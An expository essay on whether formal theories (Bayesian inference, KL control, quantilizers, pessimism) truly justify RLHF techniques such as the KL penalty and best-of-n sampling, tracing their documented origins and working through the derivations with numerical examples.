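# Post hoc formal justifications of alignment techniques: how to detect them and what they are worth

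## The training methods and what a later justification can claim

Developers of language models have adopted several training methods because the methods worked, and theorists have later shown that some of them match a result in probability theory or decision theory. A well-known case is the KL penalty, a term that developers subtract from a model's reward during training to keep the model close to the version they started with. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that the penalty follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and is not an ad hoc fix. They called their argument a "first-principles derivation" of the penalty. By then, developers had used the penalty on language models for about three years and on other sequence generators for about five.

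A *formal reading* of a method is a mathematical account of what the method computes or why it works. The reading is a *post hoc justification*, or retrofit, if someone produced it after the method was already in use and nobody relied on it to find the method. The value of such a justification depends on what people take it to show, which varies a lot.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

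Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model produces a response by sampling from this distribution, so two runs on the same prompt usually differ.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shifts this distribution towards responses that people like. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, set out the procedure in three steps:

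1. Collect comparisons. Paid labelers see two summaries of the same post and pick the better one.
2. Train a reward model on the comparisons. This is a network r(x, y) that gives a response a single number. Training fits the gap between two scores to the log odds that a labeler picks the first response over the second, so a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%.
3. Optimize the language model against the reward model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

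The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. The larger reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained, for example, had learned to overrate length. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, this model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a second set of human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

The KL penalty enters at the third step. Call the model before reward-based training the *reference model*, ρ, and the model in training π. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced the plain reward with

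R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where the coefficient β sets how heavily drift counts. Averaged over the responses that π produces, the log ratio is the *KL divergence* of π from ρ, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. With β at 0.1, the first response loses about 0.06 of its reward for having become more likely, and the second gains 0.16 for having become less so.

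Ziegler and colleagues gave three practical reasons for the penalty, none of them Bayesian. It keeps some randomness in the model's output, and it keeps the model in the range where the reward model is still valid. In their style tasks, they also asked labelers only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the penalty for diverging from the reference model as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. But in *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, he reports that several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents drop it. In one recipe he helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered reward, and the team set β to zero.

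### Best-of-n sampling and overoptimization

A reward model can also improve responses without any further training of the language model. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This takes more computation at the time of use, and as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) points out, each extra sample helps less than the one before. Best-of-n also moves the distribution of responses away from the reference model, though slowly as n grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand samples and only about 10 for sixty thousand.

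Both methods are prone to *overoptimization*, in which, past some point, a higher reward-model score brings worse responses by the true standard. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had labelers judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a different work from Lambert's textbook, warns of the same problem in best-of-n, because a larger n makes it easier to find a response that exploits the reward model's errors.

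Human labels are too expensive for measuring this effect closely, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 synthetic comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance from the model's starting point. In their setting, the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would have. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which matters because they mostly used the defaults.

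### Three theories

The formal readings of these methods draw on three bodies of theory.

*Bayesian updating* starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, which makes the fully trained model the updated distribution.

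A *quantilizer* is an agent that ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a compromise between imitating a human and maximizing a utility function that may be wrong.

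*Pessimism* means choosing whatever does best under the least favourable reward function consistent with the data. A version that needs less computation lowers a response's score when its reward estimate is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this version to best-of-n.

### Four separate claims

Someone who says that a method "is really" Bayesian inference, or quantilization, may mean any of four things:

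- The *origin claim*: the theory led to the method.
- The *equivalence claim*: the method computes, exactly or nearly, what the theory prescribes.
- The *explanatory claim*: the method works for the reason the theory gives.
- The *guarantee claim*: a theorem of the theory bounds how badly the method can do.

These come apart completely, and a made-up case shows how. A team uses best-of-n with a reward model that overrates long answers. Before picking the winner, the team takes one point off every answer longer than 200 words, and users rate the results higher. A theorist then offers a theory of length bias. According to the theory, the right correction is to subtract from each answer the average overrating for answers of its length, and correcting helps because padded answers stop winning. The theory also contains a theorem: if every corrected score lies within c points of the answer's true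 worth, the winner is at most 2c points worse than the best answer in the batch. (The winner's corrected score is at least as high as the best answer's, and each of the two can be off by at most c.)

Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose the team found its rule by luck, and the reward model overrates answers above 200 words by an average of one point and shorter answers by an average of zero. Users are happier only because short answers load faster, and the model still occasionally overrates a single answer by fifty points. Then only the equivalence claim is true. If the average overrating instead grows steadily with length, a flat deduction is the wrong correction, and if the team also took the rule carelessly from the theorist's draft, only the origin claim is true. If the team found the rule by luck and the overrating grows with length, but padded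 answers stopped winning and users noticed the improvement, only the explanatory claim is true. If users are instead happier only because of loading time, but no corrected score is ever off by more than three points, the team has only a guarantee of six points.

The KL penalty also has a mixed record. The equivalence claim is well supported, at least for a model trained to the optimum of the penalized objective. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines and notes that the result was already in the literature on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem of inferring probabilities. The explanatory claim is harder to assess because there is more than one explanation. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and variety of the original model, which pure reward maximization would destroy even if the reward were perfect. Ziegler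 and colleagues also wanted it to protect against a reward model that goes wrong far from its training data. The result from Gao and colleagues counts against the second explanation but has little bearing on the first, since they measured gold reward and not variety. The derivation takes the reward as given, and an update can be computed correctly from bad evidence, so the derivation gives no guarantee against a faulty reward model.

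### Post hoc justification and rationalization

Calling a justification post hoc denies only the origin claim, that the theory led to the method. The other three claims depend on their own evidence. A theorem proved in 2022 bounds a method from 2019 as firmly as if it had been proved before the method existed. A justification can also be post hoc when the theory is older than the method. Quantilizers date from 2015, some five years before Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n on their summarizers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats sampling several times and returning the top output as a naive way to quantilize, but that reading is still post hoc if the people who first used best-of-n got it from somewhere else.

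Even the KL penalty is an awkward example of a retrofit, because some of the theory behind it came before its use in language models. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and her co-authors. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) had used the penalty on networks that generate melodies and molecules. They derived their training methods from KL control, a branch of optimal control theory, with the original network as the "prior policy". Whether this theory guided the people who built RLHF has to be established from documents, because it can't be determined from the formula.

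Calling a post hoc justification a *rationalization* is a further charge. It means that the proponents would have kept the method, and found some derivation for it, whatever the theory had implied. The fact that the justification came after the method is weak evidence of this. Better evidence would be that the proponents present the derivation as the method's history when their own earlier papers give other reasons, or that they don't mention where the method and the theory disagree.

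Korbak and colleagues do fairly well on this test. They name the earlier users of the penalty. They concede that the Bayesian view does not yet explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, a pattern other researchers had found, and that it offers "limited guidance" on choosing training settings. But their wording is looser than their argument. They write that the Bayesian picture explains where the penalty "comes from", which a hurried reader will take as a claim about history. They also write that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", although Ziegler and colleagues had published three motivations in 2019.

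When a justification comes after the method, the theorist can choose a theory to fit it, so the fit by itself is weak evidence for the theory.

### What depends on the answer

Developers need to know how far to trust a method outside the conditions in which people have tried it. A developer who knows only that the KL penalty worked on summaries of Reddit posts has little evidence that it will work when training an agent that acts over dozens of steps. A true explanatory claim would justify trusting the method wherever the same mechanism operates, and a true guarantee would justify trusting it wherever the theorem's assumptions hold. The equivalence claim justifies less than people tend to assume. Lambert notes that the Bayesian equivalence holds only with the penalty in the objective, so it does not cover the newer recipes that set β to zero.

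Some safety proposals already rely on a formal interpretation of a training method. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses how to get useful work from a model that only predicts text by choosing what its predictions are conditioned on. It uses the Bayesian result to argue that RLHF with a penalty can amount to such conditioning, though it notes that in practice explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. If the equivalence fails in real training runs, the case for that part of the plan is weaker, even if the trained models behave well in tests.

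The origin claim also matters a good deal for how much credit to give theories of idealized agents, such as the perfect utility maximizer that quantilizers are meant to improve on. If a theory led engineers to a method that works, we know it can help people find such methods, whereas if someone matched it to the method afterwards, we know at most that it can describe one, which might still be useful but is a smaller achievement.

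Judging a particular justification takes seven steps, roughly in this order:

1. Find out from dated documents how the developers came to the method, and whether they had the theory in hand.
2. Write out the derivation in full, as for the KL penalty and Bayes' rule, so that every assumption is visible.
3. Compare the formal model with the method as people actually run it: best-of-n sampling with the quantilizer, cautious use of a reward model with pessimism.
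4. Check whether real training meets the assumptions.
5. Ask what the theory rules out, since an account that would have fitted any method explains none of them.
6. Test predictions that the theorist did not build the theory to fit.
7. Ask whether anyone would decide anything differently because of the justification.

All seven can also be applied to inoculation prompting, a recent method in which trainers explicitly ask a model for an unwanted behaviour during training so that it will not show the behaviour unasked later. Because the method is new, most of the relevant documents are easy to date.

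## Finding out how a method was actually discovered

Settling the origin claim from dated documents takes five steps:

1. Find the first use of the method, under whatever name it had then. The people who made a method popular often did not start it. The KL penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, went by "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control" in earlier work, so a search for papers on RLHF would miss its first years.
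2. Read the reasons that the first users gave, in the earliest public version of their paper.
3. Follow the citations back, starting with the one attached to the method itself. If authors credit a work for a specific technique, that is much better evidence of influence than its presence somewhere in their reference list.
4. Find the first statement of the formal reading. It helps to search for the equation, since the labels change: different authors have presented the same result about the KL penalty as KL control, variational inference and distribution matching.
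5. Look for people who knew both the theory and the method. Author lists and acknowledgements are the usual places to find them.

When the theory is older than the method, the second, third and fifth steps have to show that somebody used it.

It is hard to tell from a paper how a method was discovered, because authors present their work in logical order rather than the order in which they did it. Researchers who found a useful term by trial and error and later worked out what it optimizes will usually present the objective first, since that is easier to follow. So if the derivation is in section 3 and the experiments are in section 6, we still can't tell which came first.

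Reviewers often ask for a theoretical grounding, and authors add one, so the published version of a paper may contain a derivation that the first version lacked. If a preprint server has kept every version, comparing them takes a few minutes.

Later authors may also repeat an old result because they or their readers don't know it. Anyone who then dates the theory by the later paper will think it is newer than it is, and may mistake a method taken from earlier work for a lucky guess. This is more or less what happened with the KL penalty.

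### The KL penalty

Jaques and colleagues had already derived their methods from KL control in *Sequence Tutor* when Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty in 2020. Yet the papers that made the penalty standard seem to fit a common account, in which engineers added it to stop their models from producing gibberish and theorists noticed in 2022 that it was Bayesian inference. Where their paper introduced the penalty, Stiennon and colleagues said it was meant to keep the output varied and close to the reward model's training data, and mentioned neither Bayes' rule nor control theory. They credited a 2019 paper by Jaques and co-authors on training dialogue systems. They cited *Sequence Tutor* elsewhere, in a list of papers that apply reinforcement learning to automatic metrics, so a reader who looked up only the citation attached to the penalty would have needed another step to reach the derivation.

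A year earlier, Ziegler and colleagues had cited both the dialogue paper and *Sequence Tutor* for the penalty. They listed three purposes for it. Stiennon and colleagues repeated roughly the first two but left out the third, which was to keep the text coherent and on topic, probably because their labelers judged whole summaries and not style alone.

Ziegler and colleagues also had the formula central to the later Bayesian argument. In one experiment they replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so that they knew the true reward exactly. They then wrote down, without a derivation, the best possible model for a given β, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales. They used the formula to evaluate their training. They drew many continuations from the reference model, reweighted them, and estimated the highest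 reward any model could get at each divergence. After two million training continuations their models fell well short of that reward, though longer training closed most of the gap.

So the OpenAI team knew in 2019 what the target of the penalized objective was, but nothing in the paper indicates that they chose the objective for that reason. Their handling of β suggests they didn't. On a Bayesian view, β sets how strongly the evidence should count, and one would choose it on that basis. In some experiments, the team instead adjusted β during training until the model reached a chosen divergence from the reference model, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

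The next document back is the first version of *Sequence Tutor*, which dates from November 2016 and has a different title. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning*, started with a network that had learned from a large collection of songs to predict the next note. They wanted it to follow some rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. Rewarding the rules alone risked a model that would learn one simple tune that satisfied them. The team therefore added a second reward, the log of the probability that the original network gave to each note:

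reward = log p(a|s) + r(a, s)/c

Here a is the next note, s is the melody so far, r is the score for following the rules, and c sets the balance between the two parts. The stated reason for the extra term is practical, and from the paper up to this point, the method seems to have been tried first and formally justified later.

The next subsection connects the method to KL control. That theory starts from a prior distribution over sequences of actions and adds a yes-or-no variable, where the chance of a "yes" grows exponentially with the sequence's reward. The goal is to find which sequences are probable given a "yes", and approximating the answer amounts to maximizing the reward minus the KL divergence from the prior. In the musical case, the original network is the prior, the "yes" is the evidence, and the resulting distribution is the Bayesian posterior. Korbak and colleagues offered this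 interpretation for language models in 2022, six years after it appeared in the paper that introduced the method to this line of work.

The theory also changed the method. A full KL penalty contains the log probability under the original network and, with a minus sign, the log probability under the network in training. The simple reward above has only the first part. Suppose two notes follow the rules equally well, and the original network plays the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. A model trained to the optimum of the simple reward always plays the first note, while one trained to the optimum with the full penalty keeps the 60/40 split. Jaques and colleagues identified the missing part as an entropy term, which rewards randomness, and noted that including it required a different learning algorithm. They adapted two from the control literature, Ψ-learning and G-learning. The entropy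 term produces the randomness that Ziegler and colleagues later listed as the first purpose of the penalty.

The team's results don't suggest that they kept the full penalty simply because it worked better. They asked people online to compare pairs of melodies and collected 192 ratings. All three versions beat the original network. The simple version and Ψ-learning did not differ significantly, and G-learning did worse than both. A team choosing by these ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the full penalty, and some reason to avoid the extra mathematics. The experiments did support keeping some tie to the original network. A model they trained on the musical rules alone drifted so far that its choice of notes was close to random by the original network's standards.

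The order in which the team had these ideas is harder to establish. They wrote that their technique "has a close connection" to control theory, which is how people tend to describe something they noticed afterwards. But in the abstract of the same version they already describe deriving new methods from KL control, so the theory was not a late addition to please reviewers. They did make it more prominent in revision. The 2017 title ends with the words "with KL-control", while the 2016 title mentions only reinforcement learning. The team released its code, so its change history could show which of the three versions they wrote first.

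The people are easier to trace. The 2016 acknowledgements thank Sergey Levine, among others, for discussions of stochastic optimal control. Levine later wrote the 2018 account of control as inference that Korbak and colleagues name as the source of their perspective. Shixiang Gu, second author of the music paper, was also an author of the 2019 dialogue paper that Stiennon and colleagues credited. The control theory is older than any of this work. Jaques and colleagues cite papers by Todorov from 2006 and by Kappen, Rawlik and their co-authors from 2012. The music and dialogue papers share no authors with the OpenAI work, though, so citations are the only link between them.

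Two 2022 papers with Tomasz Korbak as first author give rather different impressions of the penalty's history. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) describe Jaques, Ziegler and their teams as applying variations of KL control. They prove that maximizing the penalized reward amounts to matching a particular target distribution. In a footnote, they remark that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the optimal model "without reference or derivation", and claim the proof, though not the result, as their own. In the Bayesian paper, Korbak, Perez and Buckley call the motivation for the penalty "not widely understood" at the start and acknowledge only near the end that their work draws on control as inference. A reader of only the opening could easily conclude that nobody had derived the penalty before.

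The penalty therefore did not begin as a hack that theorists later justified. Jaques and colleagues had the theory when they first published the method, and they took the full form of the penalty from it. That story fits OpenAI better, since its researchers adopted a component that had worked elsewhere and explained it by its effects. "Not widely understood" may also have been a fair description of readers who knew RLHF only from the OpenAI papers. But the penalty is a poor example of theory in this field only following practice. It doesn't clearly show theory leading practice either, because the first reason given in the first paper was practical and listeners liked a cruder version just as much.

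### Best-of-n sampling

Less is recorded about how best-of-n was discovered. Stiennon and colleagues introduced it in an appendix to their 2020 paper as a way to test metrics. If a metric is good, people should like the summaries that score very highly on it. They tested three of their reward models and ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one, choosing the best of up to 2,048 summaries. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward models did, and the summaries at its peak were considerably worse.

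They admitted that best-of-n was inefficient but named two merits. It is simple, and it is invariant to monotonic transformations of the scores, so only their ranking matters. Doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale doesn't change which summary is chosen, which is convenient when comparing metrics that use different scales. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lacks this property, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

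Stiennon and colleagues also gave the formula for the divergence of best-of-n in a footnote in the appendix, though readers might otherwise date it to Gao and colleagues, who used it two years later.

The team used the method for more than testing metrics. Their list of training data for the reward models includes about 4,200 comparisons in which one of the two summaries was the best of eight, as scored by the project's first reward model. So they were already using best-of-n to produce material for labelers while they were still developing the reward models. They don't explain why, but saving compute is a plausible reason, since training their larger summarizer with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days and best-of-n requires no training of the summarizer. The second step of the search therefore calls for caution, because the reasons that authors state may be true and still cover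 only part of what they did.

By 2021, best-of-n had become a way of producing the final output. The strongest version of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, sampled 64 answers and returned the one its reward model scored highest.

The theory of quantilizers came early enough to have influenced this, but the 2020 appendix doesn't mention quantilizers or credit anyone with best-of-n. This is some evidence against an influence, because the same team did credit a source when they borrowed the KL penalty. The evidence is weak, though, because authors seldom cite anyone for a trick as simple as taking the best of several attempts. The team was also familiar with the concerns behind quantilizers, since they gave longer-term worries about misaligned AI as part of their motivation.

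How Stiennon and colleagues used the method is better evidence. Quantilizers are meant to limit optimization, whereas they used best-of-n to optimize as hard as they could and see when the metric failed. A researcher who had come to the method through Taylor's theory would probably have said that small values of n are safer, and would have had an obvious reason to cite her. Anyone trained in language processing could also have learned the method from speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers had been generating lists of candidates and reranking them for decades. The public record suggests that the connection to quantilizers was made later, though an email or an early design note from the team could still overturn this account.

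### Four verdicts on origin

There are four possible verdicts on how a method was discovered. The verdict for the method's first users may differ from the verdict for the people who popularized it.

*Theory first* means that the method's inventors derived it from a theory developed for that problem. The best evidence is a dated statement of what the theory prescribes, written before the first successful run. The next best is a feature that the theory requires but that someone working by trial and error would have had little reason to add. A derivation that appears in the same paper as the first results is not enough, for the reasons given above.

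*Trial first* means that the method came out of practical work and the formal interpretation came later. The first users of such a method would probably give practical reasons for it, compare several variants and keep the one that did best, and cite no theory when they introduce it. Records of failed variants are especially useful evidence, since a team that already has a derivation seldom needs to try many alternatives. Best-of-n belongs in this category for now. That classification is based partly on what its first users did not say, so it is less secure than one based on a team's own account of how it found the method.

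*Theory imported from another field* differs from theory first because the theorists had a different problem in mind. The evidence is an older body of work and a citation or person connecting it to the method's first use. The evidence must also show that the newcomers took something from the theory and did not merely notice a resemblance. The KL penalty fits this verdict best. Control theorists had developed the mathematics for planning under uncertainty, and Jaques and colleagues took from that mathematics the entropy term and the algorithms to handle it. They noted that the algorithms were originally derived "for different motivations". If the 2016 paper had contained only the simple reward and a remark about its similarity to KL control, trial first would be the better verdict.

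*Theory forgotten and rediscovered* takes at least three documents to establish: an early statement of the formal reading, later work that uses the method without it, and a new statement by people who did not get it from the first. The last condition is the hardest to check. Matching notation or a citation to the early work suggests inheritance, while a rediscovery tends to use different notation and not mention the earlier work. The KL penalty meets the first two conditions reasonably well, if we count the practical explanations in the OpenAI papers as leaving the theory out. It fails the third, because Korbak cited Jaques in both of his 2022 papers and traced the method to KL control in one of them. Specialists still knew the theory, and he was restating it for an audience that mostly hadn't encountered it.

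## Writing out the derivation: the KL penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula that Ziegler and colleagues stated for the best possible model follows from the penalized objective alone, but interpreting it as Bayesian inference requires several further choices.

### The optimal model

Fix one prompt, and let π(y) and ρ(y) be the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a response y. The penalized objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence:

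J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ρ(y) ]

The sums run over all possible responses. In their paper on distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues find the maximum by rewriting J as a distance from a fixed target. Their argument amounts to four steps:

1. Take −β outside the sum, which leaves log [π(y)/ρ(y)] − r(y)/β inside it, weighted by π(y).
2. Write r(y)/β as the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β). The two terms then merge into one, log [π(y) / (ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β))].
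3. The products ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't sum to one. Call their sum Z and define π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution.
4. Substitute π* into the objective, which becomes J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. A network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case its best parameters are those that minimize this divergence.

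Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to responses A, B and C, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and their sum Z is 1.75. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, so A is still the most likely response although it has the lowest reward.

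Calculating the objective for three models confirms this. The untrained reference model has an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty. A model that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3.00, for a total of −1.00. The optimal model has an average reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, for a total of 0.56, which is log Z.

The penalized reward depends on the model being trained, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes a reward that does not. Korbak and his co-authors show that the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, so the usual algorithms still work. In the Bayesian paper, Korbak and colleagues wrote that one can "easily" recast the objective as ordinary expected reward. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak changed "easily" to "seemingly".

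### Prior, evidence and posterior

The Bayesian reading starts from a yes-or-no variable O, for "optimality", much like the one that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies. Korbak and colleagues set the probability of a "yes" given a response y to e^(r(y)) and use the reference model as the prior. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | O = yes) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)) / p(O = yes)

which is π* with β at 1. In their example, r(y) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

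You can sample from this posterior without training a model. You draw a response y from the reference model, accept it with probability e^(r(y)), and otherwise discard it and draw again. This requires that no reward be above zero, so we subtract 2 from each reward in the example. The acceptance probabilities are then 0.14, 0.37 and 1. About 24% of draws are accepted, and among these A, B and C appear in the proportions 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

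Korbak and colleagues regard filtering of this kind as another method for the same inference problem. They think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method for reaching it. If a trained model behaves badly, either the target was wrong or the training failed to approximate it, and the two problems need different fixes.

Training with the KL penalty approximates the posterior by variational inference, which means searching a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the posterior. The derivation begins with the log probability of a "yes" and inserts π into the sum:

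log p(O = yes) = log Σ π(y) [ ρ(y) e^(r(y)) / π(y) ] ≥ Σ π(y) log [ ρ(y) e^(r(y)) / π(y) ]

The inequality holds because the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. The right-hand side is the average reward minus the divergence from ρ, which is J with β = 1. Maximizing J therefore raises a lower bound towards a fixed quantity, and the remaining gap is KL(π‖π*). For the untrained model in the example, the gap is 0.21.

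### What the derivation does not force

**Exponentiating the reward.** Once someone has chosen the penalized objective, the factor e^(r/β) follows. Treating that factor as the probability of an event is a separate decision. Korbak and colleagues call exponentiation the standard approach and mention an alternative for strict rules, such as a ban on curse words, which multiplies the prior by 1 for permitted texts and 0 for the rest. (Their printed definition has the 1 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would produce a model that always curses. The thesis has the same slip.)

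Exponentiating the reward has some justification when the reward model is trained on comparisons. The gap between two scores then estimates the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other, so e raised to that gap gives the odds. With β at 1, the trained model's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the labelers' odds. In the example, the reference model's odds of C against B are 1 to 5, and labelers prefer C by 2.72 to 1. The product is 0.54, which is the ratio of the trained model's probabilities for C and B, 0.21 and 0.39. But a labeler's preference concerns a pair of responses, while Bayes' rule needs the probability of some event given a single response, so anyone who reads the result as Bayesian inference still has to specify that event.

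The 2022 paper is unclear on this point. Korbak and colleagues say that O is "yes" if a certain language model is optimal, yet they make the probability of O depend on a text. They also describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal in terms of the reward. Taken literally, that evidence would be far too strong, since a model optimal for reward alone always answers C. Korbak's thesis instead describes the model as optimal at "trading off fitting the prior and maximizing reward". This fits the formula better, but it puts the trade-off into the evidence, so the evidence can no longer explain why there should be one. An event about the text, such as "a reader would find this inoffensive", avoids both problems.

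Korbak and colleagues require r to be negative "for technical reasons", because e^r could otherwise exceed 1 and would not be a probability. This is harmless as long as the rewards have a maximum, since subtracting a large enough constant makes them all negative. The subtraction multiplies Z and all the products by the same factor, so the posterior stays the same. Comparisons don't fix the constant either, because they determine only the differences between scores. But the constant does affect p(O = yes). In the example, subtracting 3 instead of 2 lowers the acceptance rate from 24% to 9%, so the rate has no meaning on its own.

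The exponential appears only when the penalty is KL(π‖ρ). If the penalty is KL(ρ‖π) instead, the optimal probability is βρ(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses with β = 1, this gives about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. This penalty would also keep the model near the reference model, but it would not yield the posterior above.

Setting π* as the target leaves a second choice of direction. The choice doesn't matter if the model can represent π* exactly, because KL(π‖π*) and KL(π*‖π) are both zero there. Otherwise it can matter a lot. A model that splits its probability evenly between A and B and never answers C has a KL(π‖π*) of only 0.24, but its KL(π*‖π) is infinite because the target gives C a 21% chance. Training with the KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), so leaving out good responses may raise the loss only slightly. Variational inference normally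 uses this direction too, partly because one can estimate it from the model's own samples.

### What β means

Korbak and colleagues derive the posterior with β at 1 and remark that other values "can be absorbed into r". The algebra is correct, since one can divide every reward by β beforehand and call the result r. But this changes the probability of the event. With β at 0.25, the factor e^(r/β) is the fourth power of e^r, so the optimal model is the one that would result from four successive updates on the same score:

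| Updates | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | – | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 |

Filtering now requires a response to pass the same random test four times. C always passes, while A passes all four about once in 3,000 attempts. This would be the right calculation if the scores came from four independent sources that happened to agree. But if one reward model scored each response once, the calculation counts the same evidence four times.

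The trained model is still a Bayesian update, but only in the very weak sense that it is the correct posterior for some observation whose probability is proportional to e^(4r). Any model that produces only responses the reference model could also produce is a posterior of the reference model in this sense, because one can always choose a likelihood proportional to π(y)/ρ(y). Calling the trained model a Bayesian update is a substantial claim only if the likelihood has a meaning of its own, fixed before anyone looks at the result.

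If the reward is the log probability of a definite event, β has to be 1. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues suggest deliberately building rewards this way in *Interactions with other approaches*, the part of *Conditioning Predictive Models* on RLHF. Trainers would ask people how probable it is that an output has some property and use the logarithm of the answer as the reward. Where that isn't possible, the paper recommends at least bounding the reward, which limits how large the update can get.

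The right value of β is quite different in another of the paper's examples, where the reward is 1 when an image contains a cat and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose 10% of the reference model's images contain cats. With β at 1, only 23% of the optimal model's images contain cats. With β at 0.1, more than 99.9% do, and the relative frequencies of the different cat images stay the same. Conditioning on the presence of a cat therefore requires a β close to zero. If β is exactly zero, there is no penalty, and the relative frequencies are no longer guaranteed to stay the same, because every model that shows only cats gets the same reward.

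A reward model could also systematically understate the differences between responses. If held-out comparisons showed that the true log odds were four times the gap between scores, a β of 0.25 would correct the error, and the fourfold update would be justified. Developers could measure this ratio, and β would then be an estimate with a correct value.

In practice, practitioners have usually set β by other means. In their distribution-matching paper, Korbak and colleagues themselves call β a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning". Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to steer the divergence towards a chosen target, using a rule that Lambert reproduces. At each step, the controller computes the fraction by which the current divergence exceeds the target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by one plus a tenth of it, so β changes by at most 2% per step. Choosing the divergence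 first reverses the Bayesian order, in which the strength of the evidence determines how far the model moves.

A reader of Hubinger and colleagues commented that penalties in practice seemed much weaker than the Bayesian account requires, which might be like updating on 50 copies of each example. The reply was that the method approximates a Bayesian update only in the limit, after enough steps to converge. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because with β at 0.02 a run that converges perfectly is equivalent to updating on exactly 50 copies of each example.

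### The double dissociation argument

The derivation tells us what the penalized objective computes. Korbak and colleagues also make an explanatory claim, that the method works because it matches a target distribution. They support it with what they call a double dissociation argument:

1. Reinforcement learning without distribution matching leads to degenerate models.
2. Distribution matching without reinforcement learning works well.
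3. Therefore the matching accounts for the method's success, and the maximizing of reward does not.

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is a pair of patients, one of whom has lost ability X but kept Y, while the reverse is true of the other. This shows that the two abilities are separate. Korbak and colleagues consider two candidate causes but only one outcome, success, so their argument is closer to removing parts of a machine one at a time to see which it needs.

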